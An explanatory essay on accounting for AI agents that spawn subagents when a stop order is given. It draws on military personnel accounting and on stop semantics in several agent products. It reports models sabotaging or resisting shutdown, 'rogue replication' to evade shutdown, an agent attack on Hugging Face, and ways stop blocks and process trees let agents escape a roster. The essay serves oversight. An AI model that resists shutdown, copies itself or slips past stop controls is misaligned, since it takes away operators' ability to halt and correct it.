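# Accounting for AI agents that copy and spawn themselves when an order to stop is given

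## What has to be known before a stop order can be called complete

Accounting for AI agents means establishing which agents exist, who answers for each of them, and which can still act. It matters most when somebody orders a set of agents to stop, because nobody can confirm that all of them have stopped without knowing which agents the set includes. Armed forces do the same accounting with people. An officer who orders a company to stand down checks the replies against a roll of named soldiers, which changes slowly, with paperwork for each arrival and departure. A list of AI agents can become outdated between the order and the reply, because an agent can start four more in that time if its program allows it, and each of those can start four more.

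### Models, agents and instances

The models at issue here are language models, which are computer programs that take in text and produce text. Developers train a model to produce its weights, a file of numbers that determines how the model responds to an input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, calls these models "open-weight".

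A language model on its own only writes text. It becomes an agent when someone puts a program around it that lets it use tools and act over many steps. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes this program as a loop. The program gives the model an input, reads the output, performs any actions the output contains, such as opening a file or running a command, and gives the results back to the model. It repeats these steps until the work ends.

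This division between model and program affects how people can stop an agent. Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that a model given the task of sending an email only produces a request. The email is sent only when the program, which has access to the account, executes that request. Programs get this access through credentials, which are keys, tokens or passwords that let an agent use a service. Killing the program ends the agent, and withdrawing a credential shuts it out of one service, even if the model continues to produce text.

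Each running agent, with its own task, memory and history, is an instance, and many instances can share one model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares instances to processes in an operating system, where the same program can run several times and each run has its own number. It adds in a footnote that instances need not run on separate hardware, because one computer can process requests from several instances together. Counting machines therefore does not give the number of agents, and counting models is even less accurate.

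An agent that starts another is called the parent agent, and the one it starts is called a subagent. This arrangement is not unusual. OpenAI describes switching on "multi-agent" features in a fraction of its training and evaluation runs, so that a model can delegate work to other agents. Redwood Research reports tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

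A stop order is any instruction or technical signal meant to end the activity of a set of agents. It might be a message in an agent's conversation, a signal to its program, or the revocation of a credential before it expires. The person who gives the order works from a roster, which lists everything the order has to reach, and waits for acknowledgements, which are replies confirming that the order arrived.

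### Three conditions for completion

Let $L$ be the set of everything that is live and able to act, $R$ the roster, and $A$ the set of roster members that have acknowledged the order. $L$ includes more than running programs, since a scheduled job can still be pending when every process is idle. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists queued messages, timers, scheduled jobs, reservations and passed-on credentials among the things through which an agent's authority can persist after the agent is gone.

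The person in charge sees $A$ against $R$, usually as a percentage:

$$\text{reported completion} = \frac{|A|}{|R|}$$

What that person needs to know is whether $L$ is empty, and $L$ does not appear in the formula. A reading of 100 per cent means only that $A = R$. For it to mean that everything has stopped, three conditions have to hold as well:

1. $L$ lies wholly within $R$, so that everything live at the time of the count is on the roster.
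2. Nothing joins $L$ after the count.
3. Each acknowledgement in $A$ corresponds to a real halt, after which its sender can no longer act.

Anything that was live at the count is on the roster, because the roster covers $L$. It has acknowledged, because $A = R$, and it has halted, because acknowledgements correspond to halts. Nothing has come to life since the count, so $L$ is empty. If any one of these conditions fails, something live can be missed while the percentage stays the same. Somebody has to enforce the ban on newcomers among agents, whereas with soldiers it holds almost automatically because hardly anyone enlists halfway through a stand-down.

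### A roster of 80 and a population of 85

Suppose one agent starts 4 others, each of those starts 4, and each of those starts 4 more. The population is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85, but the roster lists only 80. All 80 acknowledge the stop order and halt. The person in charge sees that 80 out of 80, or 100 per cent, have stopped, while 5 agents, about 6 per cent of the population, are still running.

If subagents get onto the roster only through their parents' reports, the roster can easily miss exactly five agents. This happens when one of the 16 agents in the third generation fails to register, because the 4 agents it started are then missing too. The same failure one generation earlier would leave out 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 agents, about a quarter of the total. All 64 agents still on the roster would acknowledge the order, and the reading would again be 100 per cent.

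The number still running could also grow beyond five. If each of the five starts 4 more agents, 25 are running after one round. If each of the 20 new agents then does the same, 105 are running after two, which is more than the original 85. Sending the order to the same roster again, or waiting longer for replies, would not reveal any of this. Evidence from outside the roster might, such as a bill for more computing time than 80 agents could have used.

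Counts of this kind fail in three ways. New members are agents that start after someone has drawn up the roster, perhaps while the order is still on its way to their parents. Orphans are subagents, processes or tasks that keep running after whatever started them has ended. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes orphans among the failures an organisation deploying agents should plan for. Unlogged copies are instances, or sets of weights, that are not in any record available to the person giving the order.

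An orphaned subagent may have been on the roster all along. In that case, the mistake is to assume that the parent's acknowledgement also covers its subagents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) repeats an observation from earlier legal writing that stopping an agent may require intervention on each of its subagents.

### What an acknowledgement establishes

The example also assumes that the 80 acknowledgements are true. Zhu and Wang find that each of the signs commonly taken as proof of a stop proves less than it seems to. An acknowledged cancellation shows only that some endpoint accepted the request or tried to act on it. A process exit shows only that this one process ended. Token revocation shows only that the issuer no longer accepts that token. A service may still finish work that it accepted earlier, and other credentials derived from the token may still be valid.

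They then construct a case in which all three signs are present but the conclusion is false. An agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller cancels the task and receives a success reply, revokes the token, and sees the local process exit. But the message is already in the queue, where a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a completed action.

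Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, states the requirement as a testable guarantee that no further effect of a run occurs once the caller has observed the stop. Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents against this guarantee and three related ones, which cover pausing for approval, rejecting an action and resuming a run. None met all four. In some failures, tool actions took effect after the caller had observed the cancellation. The tests establish that such failures exist and how they come about, but they were too small and artificial to measure how often cancelled runs fail this way in ordinary use.

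Zhu and Wang propose a stricter procedure with three possible verdicts. "Quiescent" means that no activity under the withdrawn authority can still take effect, "not quiescent" means that the checks found something live, and "indeterminate" means that the evidence is missing or contradictory. A timeout never counts as success. The procedure handles false acknowledgements much better than a checklist does, but it starts from a list of the places where the authority could have gone, and its guarantee covers only those places. It assumes that the list includes everything live.

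The law requires less than this. Perez finds that the European Union's AI Act includes duties to suspend a system, correct it and notify other parties, but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

### Missed agents and disobedient agents

An agent may also keep running because it disobeys. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. Perez also cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which models resisted shutdown at a rate of roughly 16 per cent. Both figures measure how agents respond to a shutdown directed at them. Failure to account for an agent is a separate problem that can occur without resistance, because even an obedient agent may never receive the order.

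An experiment in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) makes the boundary fairly clear. The researchers gave agents a harmless multi-step task and sent a halt after the first or second command. They did 20 runs for each of two delivery channels and another 20 with no halt for comparison. They scored whether the agent issued any further commands separately from whether its final message mentioned the halt. This is sensible because an agent can stop without reporting the halt, or report it and keep working. But the researchers could score these agents only because they knew which ones they were running and sent each of them a halt. This method would have missed the five agents absent from the roster of 80.

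Khan's tests also separate the two faults. Khan used plain functions in place of a language model, so nothing in the tests could comply or refuse. Effects still occurred after the stop, and a better-behaved model would not have prevented them.

Agents can be too obedient. Perez describes a case where a stranger used the owner's display name to tell an agent to shut itself down and delete its files, and the agent did both. Even an agent that compliant would have kept working if its owner had sent a stop order to a list that left it out.

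The two problems sometimes overlap. A disobedient agent might send a false acknowledgement. It might also copy itself, obtain its own computing power and evade shutdown, which Reid and colleagues call "rogue replication". Its operators would then have to find unlogged copies as well as deal with an agent that will not stop. The remedies still differ. Training may make an agent more likely to comply with an order. Perez points to ordinary measures aimed at the program for an agent that will not comply: revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection. Operators can use these on a disobedient agent once they have identified it. But if they do not know that an agent exists, they cannot tell which credential it is using, and may have to revoke every credential it could be using, including those that legitimate work depends on.

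## How armed forces keep count and confirm a stand-down

The roll that an officer relies on in a stand-down depends on daily bookkeeping. Much of that bookkeeping depends on the natural fact that a soldier has one body, which is in one place at a time and cannot be copied. Software can reproduce the bookkeeping for AI agents, but agents have no equivalent of the body.

### Names first, then the total

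The U.S. Army's *Human Resources Support* (2021), a field manual for personnel staff, divides the work into personnel accounting and strength reporting. Personnel accounting tracks by name who has joined or left each unit, along with each person's location and duty status. Strength reporting turns those names into a number, so an officer who doubts the number can check it person by person.

For much of the twentieth century, the U.S. Army kept count of its soldiers with the morning report, a daily return from each company. According to the National Archives (2022), the Army created it in 1912 to track pay and benefits, and added sections on movements and locations during the First World War. Clerks also used it to work out rations, by averaging the number of men present at breakfast, dinner and supper. The reports are detailed enough for government technicians to rebuild a basic service history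 for veterans whose files were damaged in a 1973 fire.

The U.S. Army's *Personnel Accounting and Strength Reporting* (1998) lists what each clerk had to do and which document had to support each step. That detail still makes it a good guide to the method, although the Army has since revised the regulation. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists a June 2022 edition. *A New Digital Frontline* (Valentine, 2026) describes a personnel and pay system that the Army introduced in 2023 to replace more than 200 older ones.

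Every soldier on the roll has a duty status, and the 1998 edition lists 32 codes for it. Some of them leave the unit's strength unchanged and others eventually reduce it:

| Duty status | Meaning | Effect on the unit's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Present for duty | Doing normal duty, or sick or under arrest in quarters | None |
| Temporary duty | Working at another unit or place | None; the soldier still belongs to the parent unit |
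| Hospital | In hospital without a transfer to another unit | None, unless a long stay leads to a transfer |
| Absent without leave | Away without permission for more than 24 hours | None for 30 days; the unit then drops the soldier from its rolls |
| Missing or captured | Lost in action or in enemy hands | The unit drops the soldier once the status is official |

Clerks could enter only certain changes. Convalescent leave, for instance, could only follow a stay in hospital or normal duty. Each absence also needed a supporting document, such as a leave form, travel orders or a signed personnel form. Clerks could not erase mistakes on the personnel form, because a court martial might later rely on the form. They had to draw a line through the wrong entry and write in the right one, and the certifying official then initialled the correction.

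The strength for each 24-hour period follows from the one before:

$$\text{closing strength} = \text{opening strength} + \text{gains} - \text{losses}$$

Suppose a company starts the day with 120 soldiers, receives 3 and loses 5, so it ends the day with 118. Of these, 104 might be present, 6 on temporary duty, 4 in hospital, 3 on leave and 1 absent without leave. If another soldier goes into hospital the next day, that soldier's status changes but the total stays at 118. Only an arrival or a real loss, such as a transfer, a discharge or a death, changes the total.

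A transfer should produce two entries, a loss in the old unit and a gain in the new one. The Army had a code for soldiers whose new unit had reported their arrival before the old unit reported their departure, so a half-finished transfer was visible on the return. The same problem arises when whole units move between commands. According to the 2021 manual, the most common discrepancy in strength reporting is that two headquarters both count a unit on the day it moves. To prevent this, the orders give an exact date and time for the change, and the two personnel staffs talk to each other.

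### Down the units and back up

Commanders at every level are responsible for the soldiers under them. A squad leader works from a squad roster. In the exercise that Army Study Guide reproduces, the squad leader reports missing soldiers, other losses and gains. The battalion's personnel section collects the figures from its companies and passes them to the brigade, which is typically the lowest level that reports strength to the Army's central personnel command.

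A stand-down order takes the same route in the opposite direction, and the acknowledgements come back along it. The commander of the company of 118 can confirm that the 104 soldiers present have stood down, but still has to account for the other 14. The 6 on temporary duty may need to hear the order from the units they are working with. The company can telephone those in hospital or on leave. Nobody can reach the last soldier, who is absent without leave. To report honestly, the company tells the battalion that it has accounted for 117 soldiers and names the one it has not.

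The battalion can check this report against the figure of 118 from the previous return. If the company accounts for only 117 names and does not mention another, the battalion knows that one is missing without seeing the soldiers. That figure also has a source outside the company. Under the 1998 regulation, the Army's recruiting command reported each new enlistment in the United States, so a record of the soldier existed before any company received him. A parent agent, by contrast, can create a subagent and be the only source of the record that it exists.

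The count lags behind events. The 1998 regulation called for a change of status to reach the battalion's database by ten o'clock on the next duty day in peacetime, but allowed five days in war. According to the 2021 manual, an injured soldier may reach a hospital before the unit files its first report of the injury. If the network fails, units compile the return by hand and can read it over the radio.

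The return for a deployed force covers soldiers, the Defense Department's own civilians and authorised contractors, but deliberately leaves out local nationals, most foreign contractors and detainees. A separate database holds the contractors' names. Stopping everyone who works for a force may therefore require more than one list.

Under the Army's 2021 manual, higher headquarters orders a physical inventory when a unit's strength differs between the main personnel databases by two per cent or more, which is ten people in a battalion of 500. Staff settle smaller differences by comparing records. The inventory matters because it checks the roll against the people themselves, which comparing databases cannot do.

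### Why the number stays within bounds

An army can make serious mistakes in this bookkeeping and still know roughly how many soldiers it could have, because it can only enlist people born some eighteen years earlier and then has to train, equip and transport them. Even moving the soldiers it already has is slow. General George Marshall told a committee of Congress in June 1945 that the War Department's calculations in the first half of the war had made too little allowance for men who were travelling, sick or on leave at any given moment.

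If five soldiers drop out of the count and ignore a stand-down, there are still at most five of them an hour later, unless they persuade others to join. Agents can multiply on their own, as in the earlier example, where five unlisted agents became 105 in two rounds.

Soldiers also need food and pay, and both leave records outside the personnel office. A soldier left off the roll by mistake will probably complain on payday, so this error is fairly easy to discover. Extra names are harder to remove, because nobody complains about them and someone may be collecting the salaries. Pay therefore tends to leave a roll with too many names. For a stand-down, this is the less dangerous error, since an extra name does not represent anyone who could keep fighting. Agents have no such needs unless someone builds them in, for instance through permissions that lapse if nobody renews them.

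### Off the roll and still fighting

A roll can also omit people who are alive and armed, sometimes because the rules require it. A US soldier who leaves without permission is dropped from the rolls on the thirty-first day, whatever he is doing by then. Under the 1998 regulation, a soldier with an approved bad-conduct discharge was no longer counted in the unit's strength, even while still physically present. These removals are accounting decisions and don't show a commander where people are.

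Hiroo Onoda's case is the best-known example of such a mistake. The Japanese army sent him to the Philippine island of Lubang in 1944 with orders never to surrender and to hold out until reinforcements came (Taipei Times, 2014). He and three other soldiers kept following those orders after Japan's defeat in 1945. One emerged in 1950, which made the group's existence widely known, and another died soon afterwards. Japan and the Philippines searched for the remaining two over the next decade and declared both dead in 1959.

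The ruling stood for thirteen years, until a local police search party shot and killed Kinshichi Kozuka, Onoda's last companion, in October 1972. According to History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda*, the news shocked the Japanese government, because if Kozuka had been alive all that time, Onoda might be alive too. The error came to light through Kozuka's body rather than through the roll, which showed no living Japanese soldiers there.

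A young traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda on 20 February 1974, but Onoda did not surrender then. The Los Angeles Times' *Hiroo Onoda dies at 91; last Japanese soldier to surrender after WWII* describes how the government located his former superior, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, and flew him to Lubang to deliver the order in person. Onoda returned to Japan on 12 March. The headline is slightly wrong, since *Final straggler* (Dash, 2015) describes a Japanese soldier who held out longer.

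Onoda's case combines a missing roster entry with a stop order he would not accept. It is unclear how much he really did not know, and History Hit suggests that he may have found comfort in convincing himself that the war was still on. His refusal to stop led to the deaths of numerous civilians on Lubang. But his group only shrank, from four men to one, so the authorities' count was never off by more than the number of men who had gone into the jungle.

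### On the roll and absent

Afghanistan's army and police had the opposite problem on a far larger scale. Their payrolls included "ghost soldiers", people who were listed but not serving, and officials could pocket their salaries. Auditors from the US government's Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) warned in *Afghan National Army* (2015) that the army could be paying people for days they had not worked, with or without their supervisors' knowledge.

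The personnel system could not distinguish active from inactive staff or track people by their identification numbers, so the records could not show who was serving (Stars and Stripes, 2015). The defence ministry compiled its monthly totals by hand from attendance records. Some names on the rolls had no matching soldier, and the auditors also found people with no personnel records at all. A SIGAR spokesman said the problem was which soldiers the force had, as well as how many.

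The two errors can cancel out in a total. If a unit's roll of 80 names includes 5 ghosts and omits 5 real soldiers, a headcount will also come to 80, but an order sent by name will miss the 5 unlisted soldiers. Only checking each person against the names on the roll would reveal this.

Nobody knows how many Afghan ghosts there were. In a 2016 letter to the Pentagon, SIGAR compared the reported strength of 319,595 with an internal Afghan estimate of around 120,000, which an official had given to the Associated Press. The letter also cited the new police chief of Helmand province, who estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the roughly 26,000 personnel assigned there were ghosts. These are officials' estimates, but if the figure of 120,000 was right, most of the reported force did not exist.

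A better method of counting brought the official number down. By 2019 the total had fallen in a year from 314,242 to 272,465, a drop of about 13 per cent (The Washington Times, 2019). According to coalition data cited in *Afghanistan Loses 42,000 Troops in Crackdown on 'Ghost Soldiers'* (2019), much of this drop came from a change in method. The total now included only people whose existence a biometric check had confirmed, instead of relying on commanders' own reports. The police accounted for most of the change. Stars and Stripes reported nearly 25,000 fewer police than in the previous quarter, compared with 9,554 fewer people in the army and air force.

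Biometrics made it harder to invent a soldier, but the drop could also have included real soldiers who had not yet been enrolled in the new system. SIGAR later found that the US-led command paying the salaries had calculated more than $191.9 million in salaries outside that system and had paid some people who were not enrolled in it. In response to the DOD Inspector General, the command also agreed to audit the biometric numbers and physically inspect a sample of personnel records.

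If nobody replies to a stand-down order for a ghost soldier, who exists only on paper, the order looks incomplete when it may be complete, and officers waste time looking for him. If a corrupt commander replies for him, the number of confirmations rises, but officers learn nothing about who has stood down. The second case is worse because the commander may also reply for real soldiers.

### A roll made after the ceasefire

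Regular armies have their rolls before they need them. The United Nations mission in Nepal had to create one after a decade of civil war, for a rebel army whose members lived in seven main camps and 21 satellite camps. In the first stage, staff photographed each Maoist fighter and issued an identity card with a bar code, but RAOnline, which reproduces the mission's statement, notes that they had not yet verified anyone's details. In the second stage they interviewed people to establish their age and when they had joined. The mission's figures from December 2007, also on RAOnline, add up as follows:

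| Stage | People |
|---|---:|
| Registered in the first stage | 31,318 |
| Came forward only in the second stage | 932 |
| **Total** | **32,250** |
| Did not appear for an interview | 8,640 |
| Disqualified and awaiting discharge | 4,008 |
| **Verified as members of the Maoist army** | **19,602** |

The mission verified about 61 per cent of the people on its list. The other 12,648 were not all impostors. Of the 4,008 awaiting discharge, 2,973 may well have included many who had served, but they did not qualify because they had been under 18 on the cut-off date of 25 May 2006. The head of the mission said in a briefing on ReliefWeb that verification tested only age and date of recruitment, so the remaining 1,035 had presumably joined too late.

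The 8,640 who did not appear are harder to interpret. Some may never have been fighters, while others may have gone home or moved elsewhere, still able to fight. The mission disqualified them automatically, which settled their legal status but did not establish where they were. UN News' *Nepal* (2007) reported that in February 2007 the mission's head had already expressed "grave concern" that some Maoists had left the camps.

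The number of weapons gave a rough independent check on the list of people. According to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*, the mission had registered 31,252 people and 3,475 weapons by 8 March 2007, or about nine people for each weapon. That ratio needs explaining. The list could have contained many people who had never been armed, or the Maoists could have kept weapons back, and the ratio alone can't show which.

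A recruitment date was necessary because irregular forces can keep recruiting during a ceasefire. They can also split. In Northern Ireland, members of the Provisional IRA who rejected its 1997 ceasefire formed the Real IRA, whose bomb in Omagh killed 29 people in August 1998. Neither a complete list of those still loyal to the Provisional leadership nor an acknowledgement from that leadership would have covered them.

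### Which failures agents share with soldiers

Human rolls are therefore often wrong, sometimes by thousands, but the errors are limited and people can find them, for example by inspecting a barracks. If the US Army drops a soldier from its rolls by mistake, it restores the soldier as of the date of the original assignment. The 1998 regulation also includes a procedure for units that have reported a living soldier dead.

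Several agent failures have close human counterparts. Agents that ended long ago but remain on a roster are something like ghost soldiers. An orphaned agent resembles Onoda, who kept following his last orders after the army that issued them had ceased to exist. New agents that start while a stop order is spreading resemble recruits who join during a ceasefire, although the Maoists needed months to add people and a program can start an agent in moments. A scheduled job with no running process is more like a landmine than a soldier, because a landmine stays dangerous after the people who laid it have left.

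The comparison fails when agents are copied. If two headquarters count the same soldiers, the total comes out too high, so someone notices and the two staffs correct it. If somebody copies an agent along with its credentials, the roster may have only one entry for both agents. The original can acknowledge the stop order and halt while the copy carries on, and the roster will show one agent and one reply.

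## Agents that start other agents while the stop order is spreading

It is hard to prevent more AI agents from starting after the running ones have been counted. An agent can start another with a single tool call, and several current products restart agents that someone has stopped. Either can happen in the seconds between listing the agents and delivering the stop order.

### How one agent starts another

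Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts other agents in the usual way, which Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes in detail. When the model judges that part of its job suits a separate worker, it can delegate that part without being asked. It calls a tool named "Agent" with a message summarising the task, and the program around the model then starts a new instance, which normally sees the message but not the parent's conversation. By default this subagent runs in the background, so the parent keeps working and can start more subagents before the first has finished.

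The subagent gets most of the parent's tools and usually its permissions. If the main session runs in a mode that skips requests for human approval, so does the subagent, regardless of its own settings.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people instruct through chat apps, also runs its subagents in the background. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that the parent gets a receipt when the program accepts the request, without waiting for the subagent to finish. The subagent keeps the tool permissions the requester had at that moment. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, later changes to the requester's permissions do not affect subagents already running, but restrictions on the whole installation do. Every agent can also fall back on a shared set of login details, and no setting prevents this.

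In Hermes, an agent program from the AI company Nous Research, a parent agent gives each child a goal and some context. The child inherits the parent's API key, pool of credentials and most of its tools, according to the company's *Subagent Delegation*. An operator therefore cannot withdraw one child's key without also cutting off its parent and siblings. The advantage of sharing is that withdrawing the key also affects any child missing from the list.

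Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers a software kit in which the developer's own code starts the subagents. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* describes a single command that starts a subagent the first time it is called with a given name and returns the same subagent on later calls with that name. The kit used to abandon background work when the parent agent's turn ended, but Cloudflare's *Agents SDK adds background sub-agents and a unified turn entry point* (2026) announces runs that continue afterwards.

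A population can grow much faster if subagents can start subagents of their own. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation and OpenClaw allows five. Cloudflare's subagents can also start others. Nous Research disabled this by default in Hermes to prevent runaway delegation.

### Team sizes in 2026

Larger teams come from features such as Claude Code's "dynamic workflows", in which a script coordinates the agents. *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* gives a maximum of 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run. Anthropic had announced "tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in a single session", as quoted by claudefa.st. That conflicts with the limit of 16 at once, unless the announcement counted agents over a whole session or Anthropic has changed the limit. Nous Research mentions a run of 1,393 agents in a cost comparison. Redwood Research gives a far higher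 figure, tens of thousands of agents, for the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Turnover among agents matters as much as their number. A workflow that uses 1,000 agents, 16 at a time, replaces all its running agents about 60 times. If each agent worked for five minutes, a new one would start roughly every 19 seconds, so a list of running agents would be out of date within seconds.

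### What a stop command promises

The guarantees that come with "stop" differ among these products. The Hermes entry below comes from Nous Research's *Public Subagent Lifecycle API*, which covers subagents started by plugins.

| Command | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: a person stops a subagent | Stops it and refuses later messages to it from the model | For 30 seconds, the person can resume it by typing into its transcript |
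| Claude Code: the model stops a subagent | Stops it | A later message from the model starts it again |
| OpenClaw: `/stop` in the chat | Clears the queue, cancels the tree of subagents and counts any failures | Cleanup can continue after the reply |
| Hermes: a plugin cancels a subagent | Asks it to break off at the next safe point | It keeps working until then |
| Cloudflare: forced stop | Ends the subagent and everything below it at once | The next call starts it again |

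Hermes acknowledges a cancel command separately from confirming that work has stopped. It records the state as `CANCEL_REQUESTED` and does not report completion until it has observed an end state. Other agent frameworks have similar limits. According to Agno's *Cancelling a Run*, cancelling records an intention to stop, but an operation already in progress may finish, and nothing undoes its external effects. Google's Agent Development Kit passes a cancel signal down to subagents, but each component checks for it only at certain points.

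A record that an agent has ended can be misleading if the agent is stuck. When a background child agent makes no progress, Hermes interrupts it and waits 120 seconds. If the child still has not returned, Hermes closes its record as "stalled" and frees its slot for new work.

Some stop commands do not reach every descendant of an agent. In OpenClaw, stopping a particular run also cancels its descendants, but the ordinary `chat.abort` command, sent without a run number, does not cancel child runs. In Cloudflare's kit, background runs do not inherit the parent's cancel signal because they have to keep running after the turn that started them ends. Cloudflare's *Agents as tools* tells developers to cancel each background run by its run number, so they need a record of those numbers.

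A stopped agent may also start again. When a developer forcibly stops a Cloudflare subagent, any code waiting for its answer receives an error. Programmers often write code that retries after an error, and a retry here would restart the subagent. Deleting the subagent also wipes its storage, but the next call creates a new one under the same name.

Killing a process from outside may not stop an agent permanently. Claude Code can run sessions in the background under a supervisor, a separate program that restarts a session if its process exits unexpectedly, unless the user moved that session to the background by hand. OpenClaw resumes recently interrupted subagents after its central process restarts, even if somebody had killed that process. Hermes does not resume interrupted subagents, and marks their outcome as unknown because it cannot confirm which of their actions took effect.

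Automatic restarts are useful. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* presents resuming an interrupted job where it left off as a benefit. But if an operator stops an agent by killing its process, a recovery program may mistake this for a crash and restart the agent. The product's own stop command is safer if it records that the stop was deliberate.

### The race between the list and the order

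Suppose ten agents are running and the operator does everything correctly:

1. At 12:00:00, the operator lists the live agents and finds ten.
2. At 12:00:01, the program carries out a request that agent 7 had already written, and starts agent 11.
3. At 12:00:02, the operator sends the stop order to the ten agents on the list.
4. By 12:00:05, all ten have acknowledged the order and halted, and the screen shows 10 out of 10.
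5. At 12:00:06, agent 11 starts agent 12.

No agent disobeyed, and all ten acknowledgements were true. Sending the order faster would make this less likely but would not rule it out, because a request to start an agent may already be queued when the order arrives.

A limit on the number of running agents can make it harder to stop agents faster than new ones start. By default, Claude Code won't start another subagent while 20 are running, but it will as soon as the number drops. If an operator stops five of the 20 and leaves the parent running, the parent can start five more. If agents are waiting in a queue, each one that halts automatically frees a place for the next. In OpenClaw, a successful stop partly solves this problem by preventing certain queued agents from starting while the running ones shut down.

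An order that agents pass on to each other would still tend to miss the newest agents. For example, a Claude Code subagent that can send messages may receive a list of the other named agents in its session, but the program makes this list when the subagent starts and does not add agents named later.

### A simple model of the race

A small model illustrates how much the order of the steps matters. The rates in it are invented. Suppose that each agent starts another at a rate of $b$ per minute, and that the operator's stop order halts each agent at a rate of $s$ per minute. The expected number of agents, $N$, then changes as follows:

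$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (b-s)N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N(t) = N_0\,e^{(b-s)t}$$

With 10 agents at the start, $b = 2$ and $s = 1$, the expected number of agents after five minutes is $10e^{5}$, or about 1,480. If the operator first blocks the creation of new agents, $b$ is zero and the expected number is $10e^{-5}$, or about 0.07.

Without the block, the operator would halt about 1,470 agents in those five minutes and still have about 1,480 running. A screen that counted only halts would show rapid progress the whole time.

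Blocking creation late is much worse than blocking it at once, even if the stopping starts on time:

| Creation blocked after | Expected number running after five minutes |
|---|---:|
| 0 minutes | 0.07 |
| 1 minute | 0.5 |
| 2 minutes | 3.7 |
| 3 minutes | 27 |
| Never | 1,480 |

Each minute of delay multiplies the result by $e^2$, or about 7.4. To reach 0.07 without any block, the operator would have to stop agents three times as fast.

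When the expected number of running agents is 0.07, the chance that at least one is still running is about 6.5 per cent, because each of the ten original agents has a 0.7 per cent chance of still running. Waiting two more minutes would bring the overall chance below 1 per cent. Without the block, waiting hardly helps, because the chance that the population ever dies out is $(s/b)^{10}$, or about one in 1,000.

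Real populations differ from the model. Computing power is finite and products set limits, so a Claude Code session with default settings would never get near 1,480 subagents. Agents also finish by themselves. If each did so at a rate of one per minute in this example, agents would finish as fast as new ones started, and the expected number would stay at ten.

Agents also start others at different rates, so an average can be badly misleading. Suppose half of the ten agents each start one other per minute, the other half each start three, and all their descendants keep the same rates. The average at the start is still two, but the expected number of agents after five minutes is about 110,000. Agents also don't stop at a steady rate, since one that checks for cancellation only between steps may keep running through a long step.

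The model understates the operator's difficulty in one respect, because it assumes that the stop order eventually reaches new agents as well as old ones. An order sent once to a fixed list does not reach agents missing from that list, so $s$ is zero for them.

### Block, stop and list again

The safe procedure therefore begins with the block:

1. Block the creation of agents, including starts that are already in a queue and automatic restarts.
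2. Stop every agent on the list.
3. List the live agents again, stop any that appear, and repeat until a pass finds nothing.

Unless new agents are blocked from starting, a check that finds none running proves little, because an agent can start on a machine the operator has already checked. Suppose the operator finds nothing on machine A and moves on to machine B. Before the operator checks B, an agent there starts a child on A and then finishes. The operator finds nothing on B either, but the child is running on A. If new agents can't start, a check that finds nothing does show that no agents are running in the places it covered.

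Hermes comes close to this procedure in one situation. When the last person viewing a session from the command line exits, the program interrupts the session's background child agents and refuses to start new ones until somebody opens the session again. In OpenClaw, an operator can lower the permitted depth of nesting, which removes the tools for starting subagents from both existing and new subagents. The main agent can still start subagents, so the operator has to stop it too.

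Blocks in the other two products are easier to get around. Claude Code's settings can deny the "Agent" tool, but an agent that can run shell commands could presumably still start a background session with the same command people use. Cloudflare's kit lets a developer refuse outside requests before they wake a subagent, but the parent agent's own code can also start one, so the developer has to block that separately.

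The final pass also needs a list of what is running. Claude Code's screen for background sessions does not list subagents separately, so an operator has to look inside each session to find them. OpenClaw stops counting a run as active if it has no recorded end after two hours or after the configured time limit plus a short grace period, whichever is longer. This clears out dead entries but could also hide an agent that is still working.

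Cloudflare's list has the opposite fault. It includes every subagent that the parent has started and not deleted, even those that have stopped, so the operator has to delete them or check separately whether each one is running. A subagent can also start workflows, which the parent does not automatically list or control.

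## Agents and tasks that outlive whatever started them

Blocking new agents does not stop orphans, which are already running but no longer have a parent that an operator could stop. The program that started them may have finished or crashed, or the operator may have killed it, expecting everything below it to stop too. Operating systems and distributed systems had this problem decades before AI agents did, and some of their remedies also work for agents.

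### What happens to a child process

A process is a running program, and almost every process is the child of another. Linux gives each process a number and records the number of its parent. For example, an agent's program might be process 400, and a test suite it starts might be process 401, with 400 as its parent.

A kill signal ends only the process that the sender names, so any child process it started keeps running. Linux gives the orphaned child a new parent, usually process 1, called init, which starts when the machine boots. A program can also register to become the new parent of its orphaned descendants. According to the Arch Linux manual page *PR SET CHILD SUBREAPER.2const*, an orphan goes to its nearest living ancestor that has registered, and that ancestor receives a signal when the orphan ends.

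The new parent can therefore find out when the orphan ends, but Linux overwrites the record of which process started it. Process 401 now lists process 1 as its parent. An operator who searches for everything below process 400 won't find process 401 or anything it has started.

### Leftovers from coding agents

Users of several coding agents have reported orphans like this. SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)* reposts a complaint from Claude Code's public issue tracker that subagent processes stay alive after the parent session crashes, times out, exits normally or is stopped with Ctrl+C. The symptoms are plausible, but SynapseAI blames an OpenClaw configuration problem, which is an odd cause for a fault in a different product. Its suggested fix is also crude, because it kills every process whose command line contains "claude" followed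 by "--resume", which could include a session that somebody had resumed on purpose.

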